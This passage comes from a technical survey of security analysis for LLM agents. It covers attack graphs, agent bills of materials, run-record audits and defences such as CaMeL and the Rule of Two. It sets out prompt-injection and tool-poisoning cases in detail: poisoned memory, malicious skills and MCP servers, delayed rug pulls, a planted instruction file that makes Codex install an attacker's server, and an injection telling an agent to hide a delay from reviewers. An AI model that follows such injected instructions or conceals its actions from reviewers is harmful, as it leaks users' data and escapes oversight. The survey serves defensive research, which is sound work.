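| Guard | Looks for permitted lists, path restrictions, authentication, sandboxes and similar protections | 3,075 (13%) |
| Privilege | Looks for explicit statements of permission in the code | None |
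| External effect | Assigns an effect, such as a changed file, from the category of operation | All, by definition |

On these repositories, the graph added evidence about whether an outside value might reach each listed operation and whether the code contains something that looks like a guard. Cui does not treat the trust-boundary figure as a separate result, because the counts for dependencies and boundaries are identical. The program found no privileges because they usually depend on the account that runs the software, which the source code does not specify.

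A guard shown in the graph may not work. Flowise's list of permitted launch commands would have counted as a guard, but OX Security's researchers bypassed it in a single step. Cui therefore labels guard edges "may guard" and uses similar wording for dependencies and trust boundaries.

The evidence is most limited for calls to external tools. AgentSecGraph traced the inputs of 84% of operations that write files, but of only 11% of the 5,344 external tool calls, and it found a possible guard for 1.4% of those calls. These figures are little evidence of how safe the calls are, but they mean that someone analysing an agent with many MCP servers would have to fill in much of the graph by other means.

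Cui reports no precision or recall. A separate exercise reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was a possible vulnerability still in disclosure, and 20 were adequately protected under the conditions tested. These cases support the argument that a dangerous operation is often harmless in context, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often AgentSecGraph is right.

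Another test compared three versions of the graph on nine cases from two repositories. The full graph kept 91% of the relevant context, a version with only the operation and its effect kept 40%, and a version with only the operation kept 20%. This result was almost inevitable because each case had five items of context, and the reduced versions had room for only two and one of them, respectively.

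The whole run took 50.8 minutes on a laptop. The analysis follows values only over short distances in the code. It is also weaker for JavaScript and TypeScript than for Python, which is the main language of 51 of the 67 repositories.

### Bills of materials for agents

Companies that buy software often cannot read its source code, but they can ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components so that buyers can check them for known flaws. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a similar list of minimum elements for AI systems. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the list is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the document calls a bill of materials "not sufficient" for security and recommends connecting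 it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

An inventory of an agent's parts is little use for an attack graph unless it includes the links between them. A list of three agents and an email tool does not show which agent can send email. Wang, Hou and their colleagues used AgentFlow's component graph to generate bills of materials for 98 of 100 projects, with 2,295 components and 1,008 links. Trusera's program listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no links. Cisco's listed 141 items and 22 links.

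*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) instead records an agent's authority: how far it can act without approval, what its tools can change, how broad its credentials are, what it remembers and what it logs. A company can compare the records for two versions of an agent before releasing the new one. In a test on 13 open-source agents, the comparison caught all 33 changes that the researchers made, such as removing an approval step. Every change was to a field in the record, so the test only checked whether a program can compare two records. The comparison will not find a tool that the developer leaves out of the record.

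The same study scored how well investigators could reconstruct an incident from each agent's logs and other records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that search collections of documents averaged 21.0. Many existing agents would therefore supply little data for a graph based on run records.

### Agent-BOM: from parts to events

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joins the inventory to the run records in a two-layer graph called Agent-BOM. The static layer contains what exists before a task begins, including the agent, its model, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The run-time layer contains what happened during the task: outside text that arrived, the agent's goal, context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and the results.

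Edges within the run-time layer record the order of events and how one may have influenced the next. Other edges connect the layers, for example by linking an action to the tool it used or the context to the memory it came from. Edges also represent messages between agents. Both nodes and edges carry security details, such as the source of a text and whether the user confirmed an action.

An audit has four steps. If the office assistant had fallen for the supplier's page, the audit might go like this:

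1. Find an entry point, which is something suspicious in the record. Here it is an email with an attachment to an address that the employee never mentioned.
2. Trace backwards. The email followed from a decision, the decision from a context that contained the supplier's page, and the page from the web-fetch tool. The record marks the page as untrusted.
3. Trace forwards. The email server accepted the message, so the document has left the company. The audit also checks whether the assistant saved the page's instructions in memory, where they could affect later tasks.
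4. Compare the path with a rule. Agent-BOM's rule for misuse of a tool requires dangerous arguments, an untrusted influence on the call, and an effect beyond the original task.

This audit traces an event back to its causes, so it can explain a breach but, unlike an attack graph, cannot reveal a path that nobody has used yet.

Backward tracing also cannot always identify which input caused an action. The record can show that the supplier's page was in the context when the model sent the email, but so were the employee's request and every tool description. If the page contained the attacker's address and the email went to that address, the connection is clear. If the page only contained a suggestion to be "thorough" and the assistant attached too many files, an auditor would have to rerun the task several times without the page to find out whether it made a difference.

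### Four attacks on OpenClaw

Li and colleagues built Agent-BOM as a plugin for OpenClaw, the personal assistant that MATRA's developers also studied. Using GPT-5 as the model, they reproduced four attacks that together cover the ten categories in OWASP's list of risks for agents.

| Scenario | Where the trouble starts | What the audit reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | The attacker presents a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saves it | In a later session the agent retrieves the rule and deletes its own working folder |
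| Malicious skill | A weather skill contains hidden code | The agent runs the skill, which reads private settings and sends them to an outside address |
| Altered message | An attacker changes the task that a planning agent sends to another agent | The second agent adopts the wrong role and passes the error to a third |
| Rogue agent | One agent's own instructions tell it to bypass confirmation for emails | A second agent saves this as the user's preference and later sends an unconfirmed email |

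The memory attack best shows what the two layers add. The harmful command enters in one session and runs in another, so a log of the second session alone would show the agent following its own saved rule. Agent-BOM connects the sessions through the memory entry, which belongs to the static layer and persists between them. The connection is unusually easy to establish because the same command appears in the attacker's text, the memory and the tool call.

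These are demonstrations, and Li and colleagues report no precision, recall, running time or storage use. They also describe no audits of harmless sessions, which would reveal false alarms. In the skill scenario, they installed the malicious skill themselves and edited the agent's memory so that it would run. They compare Agent-BOM with other methods in a table based on their own judgements, where only Agent-BOM fully answers all six of the questions they chose. Some of the rules also depend on decisions that a graph search cannot make, such as whether a goal has drifted from the user's request.

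Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing records produce incomplete paths, and that shared memories and long chains of agents are particularly difficult. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the records while they are being collected or stored, which a company would have to ensure. The malicious skill ran code on the same machine as the agent, and code with enough access could alter any records kept there. The records are safer on a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change them.

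### Reports and observations

Even an accurate agent log records only what the agent asked for. A log entry for a command does not prove that the command ran, and one that ran may have started other programs that are missing from the log. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) therefore keeps the agent's reports separate from what was observed at the operating system level, such as new processes, changed files and network connections.

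Matching commands to processes by time alone could blame the wrong agent if two agents each run a command at the same moment and a file disappears. ExecWeave links a command to a process only when exactly one observed process fits, and otherwise leaves the link out. It can still link the wrong process if it missed the real one and observed a similar one, as happened in tests with missing evidence.

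Observing a run also slows it down. In tests of three workloads on Linux, ExecWeave's portable collector increased the median running time by between 62% and 409%, so a ten-minute job would take between 16 and 51 minutes. A company might accept that delay while investigating an incident, but probably not for every task.

Run records describe only what happened, however complete they are. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, defines its execution graph for a single run. If the office assistant has handled 500 requests without ever reading a web page, opening a file and sending an email in the same session, a graph of all 500 runs will not contain the attack path. A graph drawn from the code will contain it from the first day, along with many paths that no model would ever take. Wang, Hou and their colleagues suggest using the code to find possible paths and then testing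 them on the running program. The tests matter because the same chain can succeed most of the time with one model and never with another, as Zhao and colleagues found in their census of tools.

Code analysis can miss the tools that an MCP server offers, because the source code may name only the server's address, while the server supplies its list of tools at run time. Run records show the server's replies, but nothing beyond them.

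### When no one holds the whole graph

When an agent calls a remote server, the function runs on the server owner's machines. *MCPShield* (2026) distinguishes the reply, which the agent's side receives, from the sequence of actions that produced it, which happens in the server's environment. Neither AgentFlow nor Agent-BOM can reconstruct those actions from the agent's side.

Suppose the company replaces the office assistant's web-fetch tool with a research service from another firm, which is itself an agent that searches the public web. The assistant sends the service a question and gets a summary back.

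| Party | What it can record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's company | Tool descriptions, calls, arguments and replies | Which pages the service read, and who else received the question |
| The research service | The question, the pages and its own agent's steps | The assistant's other tools, and what it does with the summary |
| The email provider | Messages and recipients | Why the assistant sent them |
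| The owner of a web page | The page and the requests for it | Whose assistant eventually received its contents |

The company draws a graph in which a reputable supplier sends text to an assistant that can read private files and send email. The graph has no untrusted source, so it shows no attack path. The research firm draws a graph in which the public web influences its agent, but that agent holds no private documents and cannot send email, so there is nothing to steal. Both firms describe their own systems correctly, but the attack path appears only when someone joins the two graphs. It runs from a web page, through the research agent's summary, to the assistant, the shared folder and the email tool.

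The employee's company can allow for this without the other firm's help by treating every remote server as if strangers could write its replies and read its arguments, unless it has good evidence otherwise. This reverses MulVAL's treatment of missing connections. It also produces false alarms, for example for servers that only perform calculations on their own machines.

A bill of materials could reduce those false alarms if it recorded whether text from outsiders can reach the replies, who receives the arguments, and whether another agent handles them on the way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a sample entry for an MCP server with a name, version, digital fingerprint, permissions, signature and date of last audit, but none of these facts. The customer also cannot check the fingerprint of a program that runs on someone else's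 machine. A signature proves who issued the entry, but not that the entry is true or that the server will behave the same way tomorrow.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) covers software that a supplier runs as a service and tells organisations to request bills of materials as well as produce them. Organisations may find it harder to agree on what the entries mean. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine that many parts of the G7's list for AI are difficult to define in a way that works across organisations.

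After an incident, the firms could try to join their run records. Wong and Chen note that separate records from an MCP client and server do not give a complete view unless the client passes on an identifier that both sides store. Even then, the research firm would have to keep its logs long enough and be willing to share them, even though they may reveal its suppliers or contain other customers' questions.

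The employee's company is better able to break the path than the research firm. The research firm can filter what its agent reads, but it does not know which customers have connected its summaries to an email tool. The employee's company does know, and it can restrict whom the assistant can email and which private files it can open. It must also limit what the assistant puts in its questions to the research service, because those questions leave the company too.

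## Tool servers that change after approval

An attack graph describes an agent's tool servers as they were when somebody drew it. A server's owner can later change the descriptions of its tools, the results it returns or the code it runs. If an employee approved the office assistant's email server in March, that approval covered only the March version, and by April the graph may be wrong about what the server does.

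Security researchers call a deliberate change of this kind a rug pull. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of delayed tool poisoning in which a weather tool's description changes after the third call. The new description tells the agent to read the computer's configuration file and collect the keys in it.

### An email tool and a launch command

The first malicious MCP server that researchers reported in real use was `postmark-mcp`, a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It let agents send messages through the email service Postmark. Its developer had copied Postmark's official server and published it under the same name. According to the security company Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an address at a domain linked to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*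 (2025) also identifies version 1.0.16 as the one that turned malicious.

Published dates suggest that the postmark-mcp package became malicious within days of its upload, although Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that work well for months first. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. If both dates are right, the 15 clean versions covered only two days, so a large number of versions is poor evidence that a tool has a long record of safe use. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week.

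In the office assistant, this attack path would have a single step, the employee sending an email. The model's resistance to prompt injection would make no difference, because the server adds the extra recipient after the model makes its call. A confirmation box would not help either, since it shows what the host sends to the server, not what the server does next. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working.

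The other case concerns the command that starts a local server. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that the code editor Cursor asked for approval the first time a server appeared in a project's configuration, but tied that approval to the server's name. Someone who could edit a shared repository could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project. The researchers named the flaw MCPoison and reported it on 16 July 2025. Cursor released a fix on 29 July and now asks for approval again after any change to the configuration, even an added space. Tenable lists the severity as 7.2 out of 10 and reports no attacks before the disclosure.

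An analyst could have included the MCPoison path in the attack graph from the start, because everyone who could edit the repository could also edit the launch command. It would have been a mistake to treat the approval as blocking that path permanently.

### Staged attacks in TrustShiftProbe

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, measured what happens when a server's results change partway through a job. Their malicious server counts the agent's calls and starts to cheat at a chosen point, N, which they call the trust horizon. If r_t is the honest result of call t and A is the attacker's alteration, the agent receives

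r_t when t < N, and A(r_t) when t ≥ N.

If N is 0, the server is malicious from the start. With any larger N, a reviewer who stops testing before call N sees only honest results. The tool descriptions, schemas and code that the host can inspect do not change.

The benchmark has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attacks and four kinds of server: financial data, navigation, browser control and code repositories. GPT-4o wrote the tasks and the true and false values that a program uses to score the answers. Each agent worked with one server and could make up to 15 calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted only sessions in which the agent received an altered result. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the false value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

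They ran the tasks with and without SHIELD, their own defence, which checks results before the agent sees them.

| Model | Attack success rate | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.2% | 40.7% |
| o4-mini | 69.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 41.0% |
| All sessions | 69.5% | 42.7% |

In the census of public tools, GPT-5 resisted all 75 attempts to make it email a local file to an attacker. Here the attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time. Developers train models to ignore instructions in tool results, but a false share price contains no instruction to ignore. The results for each attack show the same contrast. These are simple averages over the six models:

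| Attack | What the server does after call N | Success | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service denial | Returns empty results | 99% | 99% |
| Dependency hijack | Cuts the data short, as if another service had failed | 53% | 37% |
| Metadata omission | Removes notes that mark data as private | 91% | 42% |
| Partial authorization failure | Reports success but withholds the restrictions on using the data | 94% | 37% |
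| Entity spoofing | Returns real data about the wrong company or repository | 91% | 74% |
| Semantic reversal | Turns "pass" into "fail", or reorders the records | 88% | 39% |
| Feature drift | Shifts the values slightly with each call | 77% | 40% |
| Tool scope escalation | Tries to get secrets unrelated to the tool's job | 9% | 7% |
| Cross-tool lateral movement | Collects secrets in small pieces over many calls | 24% | 12% |

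Rostamzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that disruption succeeds and theft fails is too simple. Collecting secrets in small pieces worked 55% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, though never on GPT-5. When the server removed the privacy notes, every model revealed restricted data to its user in at least 75% of sessions. The 99% success rate for denial of service is weak evidence about the models, because no agent can report data it never received.

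The paper also claims that the honest early calls make the agent less suspicious, but its experiment cannot show this because it reports no results for N = 0, where there are no honest calls. An agent that asks about one company and receives plausible figures for another has little reason to be suspicious even on the first call. The delay clearly helps an attacker get past a review done before call N, but whether it also makes the model more trusting is untested.

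An attack graph should include attacker goals other than leaks. A graph whose only goal is "a stranger reads the salary list" cannot represent a server that makes the employee act on a wrong number. The benchmark probably understates the harm such a server could do, because its tasks only retrieve information and never involve payments or other actions that are hard to undo.

### What SHIELD costs and what it misses

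SHIELD sits between the server and the agent and learns from the early calls what normal results look like. It then checks each result in up to three stages:

1. It looks for suspicious field names, unexpectedly empty results, and missing values that earlier results contained. This takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.
2. It compares numbers, fields and record counts with those in the early results. The first two stages together take a few milliseconds and need no language model.
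3. It asks a language model whether the result is plausible, given the task and an earlier honest result. This costs one model call for every result that gets this far.

If a stage raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the result and gives the agent an error message. The paper's main figures rely on the first two stages, and it gives no price or delay for the third. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest running the third stage in the background, which would avoid the delay, but the agent might then act on a result before that stage had finished checking it.

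SHIELD wrongly flagged an average of 7.7% of honest calls, a rate the researchers call low, with results ranging from 1.0% to 15.5% depending on the attack tested. At the average rate, an honest session of 15 calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. They probably cluster in certain sessions, so the true chance should be lower, though still high enough to annoy people. SHIELD classified 66.2% of calls correctly overall, but only 24.5% in the dependency hijack tests.

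The benefit depends heavily on the server. Attack success fell from 70.6% to 26.8% for browser control and from 73.8% to 28.9% for financial data, but only from 63.7% to 50.7% for navigation and from 70.0% to 64.7% for repositories. Repository results have many fields and vary a lot, so an altered result is harder to notice. Entity spoofing still works because the data is genuine and correctly formatted but describes the wrong entity.

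SHIELD also depends on the server behaving honestly at first, because a server that cheats from the first call corrupts the record of normal behaviour. A server that shifts its values slowly enough may never cross a threshold. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and they drew up the list of suspicious field names with their own nine attacks in mind.

### When the agent adds a server

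In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that changes the graph's structure. A coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install a known malicious package, following an instruction file in the downloads folder. Coding agents look for such files in the folder where they start, because developers use them to explain how a project works. A website can save a file to the downloads folder without the user clicking anything, but nobody knows how this one got there.

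Forever researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet tried the file on OpenAI's Codex. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in. Before starting on the user's task, Codex added a tool server to its own settings. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session starts the attacker's server, whatever project the user opens. The attack works only if the user runs Codex in the downloads folder and has marked that folder as trusted, which happens once someone has worked there.

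Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers needed a different attack. In about half of attempts, their file led it to redirect its traffic through a server they controlled. The traffic contained the user's login token, which let them use the account as if they were the user.

Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers sometimes run an agent in the downloads folder, so the opportunity for attack seems common, at least among those customers. Forever sells monitoring for agents, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that nobody has independently checked its figures.

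In a MulVAL graph, an attacker moves between machines that the analyst has already listed. The Codex attack adds a node, the new server, and edges from it to every later session. Datalog cannot create the node by itself, because a rule can only draw conclusions about things that the facts already name. The analyst can get around this by including a placeholder from the start, which stands for any server an attacker might add:

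```
hasServer(Agent, attackerServer, Laptop, User) :-
    steersAgent(Attacker, Agent),
    runsOn(Agent, Laptop, User),
    mayWrite(Agent, serverSettings).
```

One placeholder can represent every local server an attacker might write, because any such server can do whatever the user's account allows. The rule also shows that stopping the agent from writing to the settings that list its servers cuts the attack path.

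### Why rescanning is not enough

Networks also change as administrators add machines and install updates, and a supplier's update can be malicious. Analysts therefore rescan the network and redraw the graph, which takes a program seconds or minutes. Similarly, a host can request a server's tool list again and compare it with the old one.

Changing the wording of a tool's description can alter an agent's behaviour, even if no program file, permission or version number changes. For example, if the description of the web-fetch tool gains a line telling the model to check every page against the files in the shared folder, the assistant may open confidential documents whenever it reads a web page. A network scanner can look up a version number in a catalogue of known flaws, but no such catalogue exists for dangerous sentences. A program can detect at once that the wording has changed, but somebody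 still has to read it and judge how a model will respond.

Choosing when to check for changes is also harder. The weather tool in Bühler and colleagues' example changes after three calls, so a scan at the start of the session would miss the change. A malicious remote server could also send one description to a scanner and another to a customer. The comparison therefore has to use the list that the host itself receives, each time it receives one.

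An analyst can prepare for changes that no scan has found yet by marking one server at a time as hostile and rerunning the rules, similar to how MulVAL tests for undiscovered flaws. If the email server becomes hostile, the attacker gets every message without needing anything else. If a sandboxed web-fetch server becomes hostile, the attacker can influence the model through every fetched page, but still needs the email tool or a web address to extract a confidential document. The analyst can then see which servers need the most scrutiny before an update.

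### What an attacker keeps

Monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses a capability, holds for agents when the attacker has taken or stored something. The attacker keeps a leaked document, and a stolen login token works until it expires or the user cancels it, even if someone deletes the file that caused the theft.

Saved instructions also persist. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious code library wrote an instruction file for Codex. The file told the agent to add a five-minute delay to a program and omit the delay from the summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of a malicious library, which can already run code. That is fair regarding the attacker's immediate power, but removing the library would not necessarily remove the file, so the graph needs a separate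 node for the file.

The assumption fails for influence over a conversation. Suppose the office assistant reads the supplier's page on Monday and the employee then closes the session. The attacker's text disappears with the context and won't affect Tuesday's session unless the assistant saved something. A graph with a single node for the assistant would still show it under the attacker's influence on Tuesday, and would connect Monday's web page to a salary list that the assistant opens that day. This is the safer kind of error for a defender, but it would be much more common than on a network because people often end sessions.

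Giving each session its own node removes these false paths. Anything that outlasts a session, such as memory, settings or an instruction file, becomes a store, and one rule connects them:

```
steersSession(Attacker, Later) :-
    steersSession(Attacker, Earlier),
    mayWrite(Earlier, Store),
    loads(Later, Store).
```

Monotonicity is then a reasonable assumption within a session, as long as the host doesn't trim the context. It is also reasonable for each store until somebody cleans it. This rule covers the server that Codex added and the poisoned memory in the OpenClaw tests. Clearing the context is therefore only a partial remedy, since the next session may load the same instructions again.

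Neither version explains `postmark-mcp`. Monotonicity concerns what an attacker gains through the steps in the graph, but the developer gained access to people's email by publishing an update, which was not one of those steps. A graph would have contained that path only if it already treated the email server as possibly hostile.

### Pinning, signing and re-approval

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a package, preferably with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would not have received the hidden copy line. But pinning also delays fixes, so someone who pinned Anthropic's Git server in the summer of 2025 would have kept its flaws until they changed the pinned version. A host can also fingerprint the list of tools to detect any change to a description.

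A pin has to cover contents, because someone else can take over a name. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes a study of 8,565 files that websites publish to guide agents. Researchers at Pandex found 237 references to packages that were missing, misspelled or otherwise out of date. They published test programs for agents to find, and the first agent ran one within four minutes.

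A publisher can sign a package with a secret key, which lets anyone check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Signing stops a stranger from replacing the package, but it does not protect against a publisher who turns malicious, as with `postmark-mcp`, where the same developer released both the clean and the harmful versions. However, a user who insisted on Postmark's own signature would have rejected this copy from its first version.

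Re-approval means asking the user again after a change, as Cursor now does. It works only if the host checks the part that changed. If the approved command fetches the newest version of a package, the code it runs can change while the command stays the same, so a host that compares only the command will not ask again.

| What changes | Pinning | Signing | Re-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases a harmful version of a local server | Keeps the old version | Misses it | Catches it if the host asks before updates |
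| A stranger replaces the package | Catches it with a fingerprint | Catches it | Catches it only if the host compares the code |
| A tool's description | Catches it if the host fingerprints the tool list | Misses it if the publisher made the change | Catches it if the host compares tool lists |
| The launch command | Catches it if the host fingerprints the configuration | Usually doesn't cover it | Catches it |
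| The code on a remote server | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Results from an unchanged server | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The agent adds a server | Catches it if the host refuses unpinned servers | Catches it if the host accepts only known signers | Catches it if the agent cannot give the approval |

"Catches it" in the last column means only that the tool prompts the user. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes tests by the security company Adversa AI on projects that come with their own tool servers. In all four coding tools, accepting a single prompt to trust the folder started the servers, and the default answer was yes. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt mentioned MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off, but a later version removed that choice. Claude Code showed no prompt when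 it ran on an automated build server.

Limits on a server's access work even if nobody notices that the server has changed. AgentBound runs each server in a container that allows only the files, network addresses and secrets on a declared list. Bühler and colleagues generated such lists automatically for popular servers, and the developers who replied accepted 80.9% of them without corrections. The container added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. However, the container cannot stop a server from misusing access that it legitimately needs. The hidden copies from `postmark-mcp` went out as ordinary email, so a rule that let the server contact only Postmark would probably have let them through. Checking the recipients in the company's email logs, as Koi advises, would have revealed them.

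## CaMeL and containment between agents: removing attack paths by design

A defender who has found an attack path has to choose where to cut it. In the office assistant, every path runs through the model and its context, so an analyst who asks only whether text from one tool can reach another will connect every tool to every other. Nine tools give 9 × 8 = 72 connections, and every combination looks dangerous. Removing the model would cut every path, but it would also disable the assistant, because legitimate requests pass through the model too.

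Developers can instead train the model to refuse hostile instructions, or put a filter in front of it. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, describes how a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences. Attack success rates for most of them had originally been reported as near zero. When attackers could revise their wording after each failure, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Some of the 12 were defences against jailbreaks, and newer models resist injection far better. But even a very resistant model only lowers the chance of a step on the graph, which a cut would remove.

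### Where to cut 24 paths

Suppose the company gives the assistant nine tools. Three bring in outside text, from web pages, supplier catalogues and a public forum. Four read private data, from the shared folder, the customer database, the calendar and the staff chat. Two send text out, by email and by replying on the forum. For simplicity, the web-fetch tool opens only addresses the employee has typed, so it cannot carry data out. An attacker needs one tool of each kind, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths.

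| What the company blocks | Paths left | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| The email tool only | 12 | Sending email |
| Both outbound tools | 0 | Sending anything |
| All three tools that bring in outside text | 0 | Research on suppliers and the forum |
| All four tools that read private data | 0 | Any help with the company's own documents |

Blocking the email tool halves the number of paths but barely hinders the attacker, who can post the data on the forum instead. Blocking both outbound tools is the smallest cut, but the employee then has to copy every draft into an email by hand. The company could instead keep the email tool and limit it to colleagues' addresses, or have the employee confirm each message. Either option preserves more usefulness, but the cut then depends on the address list or the employee's attention.

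### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb describe cuts like these without requiring a graph. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Giving up the tools that provide any one of the three removes all 24 paths.

The trifecta covers only data theft. If the assistant could also delete files, a hostile web page might lead it to empty the shared folder, which wouldn't require any data to leave the company.

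Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more harms by widening the third property. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three in a session must have supervision, such as approval of its actions by a person. Meta's example is an email assistant. Its developer can let it read only mail from trusted senders (dropping A), give it no access to real data (dropping B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (dropping C).

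The rule applies to each session, so the company can cut the attack path at a different point for each task. The office assistant could research suppliers in one session without the private tools, and prepare contracts in another without the web. Meta also allows an agent's tools to change during a session. For example, the agent could browse the web first and then lose its outbound tools before it opens internal systems. It must not regain them later in that session, because any hostile page it has read stays in the context.

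Willison welcomed the addition of state changes but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters to the user, so an agent without B can act only somewhere like a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". This definition of B resolves the objection but makes B harder to judge. In the GitHub attack, for example, an injected issue could have led the agent to damage the public Pacman game. The rule forbids that arrangement only if the owner counts a public hobby project as a sensitive system.

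Meta says the rule also does not address misinformation or agents' errors. An agent with only A and B can still give the employee a false summary of a hostile page, and one with only B and C can still cancel the wrong bookings by mistake.

Removing attack paths this way limits the tasks an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner, who helped devise the GitHub attack, and ten others. The paper's designs explicitly prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A company that wants one assistant to read the web, open contracts and write to clients in the same session needs a more selective way to remove attack paths.

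### How CaMeL splits the model

CaMeL (from "capabilities for machine learning") makes that finer cut by dividing the model's work between two models. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in March 2025. It builds on a design that Willison had published in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, a request then runs like this:

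1. The planner, a model that sees the user's request but no tool results, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program lists the tool calls needed for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, a second model without any tools. The reader returns a value in a set form, such as an email address.
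4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags. The policy is a small function that allows or refuses the call, and the system can ask the user to decide doubtful cases.

When the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's page, the planner first writes the program. The program then fetches the page, including its hidden instructions, has the reader summarise it and shows the result. The reader may well follow the hidden instructions, but the worst it can do is give the employee a bad summary, because it cannot open a file or send an email and the program contains no such calls.

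The attacker has a better chance when the employee does want to send something. Suppose the request is to email the project drawings to the contact named on the supplier's page. With simplified names, the program is:

```
page = fetch(supplier_page)
address = ask_reader("Find the contact's email address", page)
drawings = read_file("project drawings")
send_email(to=address, attachment=drawings)
```

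An attacker who can edit the page can put their own address there, or use hidden text to make the reader return it. Every call still happens as planned, but the drawings go to the attacker. Willison's 2023 design had this flaw, and CaMeL uses the tags to deal with it.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `page` | The web | Anyone |
| `address` | The reader, from `page` | Anyone |
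| `drawings` | The shared folder | The employee and colleagues |

The policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. The address fails that test, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the employee to approve it. If the employee approves without checking the address, the attack still succeeds.

In an attack graph, CaMeL removes the edge from the web page to the choice of tool. An edge from the page to a tool's arguments remains, with more conditions attached:

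```
canRead(Attacker, File) :-
    plannedCall(sendEmail, Recipient, File),
    controlsValue(Attacker, Recipient),
    policyAllows(sendEmail, Recipient, File).
```

The first condition depends on the employee's request, and most requests don't create such a path. The third depends on how well the policy is written. Neither depends on whether a model follows injected instructions, which was the least certain step in the GitHub and Git attacks.

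### What CaMeL leaves open

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software. Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" it, but they also say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison shares the worry about policies and admits that he finds such rules hard to think through.

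CaMeL's guarantee covers which calls can happen, but not whether their results are true. An attacker can also influence which branch of a program runs. If the employee asks the assistant to order a part only if its price is below €500, whoever edits the price decides whether the order goes out, and CaMeL allows either outcome because both were in the plan.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's tags miss information that leaks through a branch the program does not take. Suppose a program sets `answer` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a confidential file mentions a merger. If the file doesn't mention one, the program skips the change and `answer` never gets the file's tag. Anyone who sees "no" can then tell that the file doesn't mention a merger. Many security systems tolerate a leak as small as one yes-or-no answer, but a program that runs many such tests could leak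 more.

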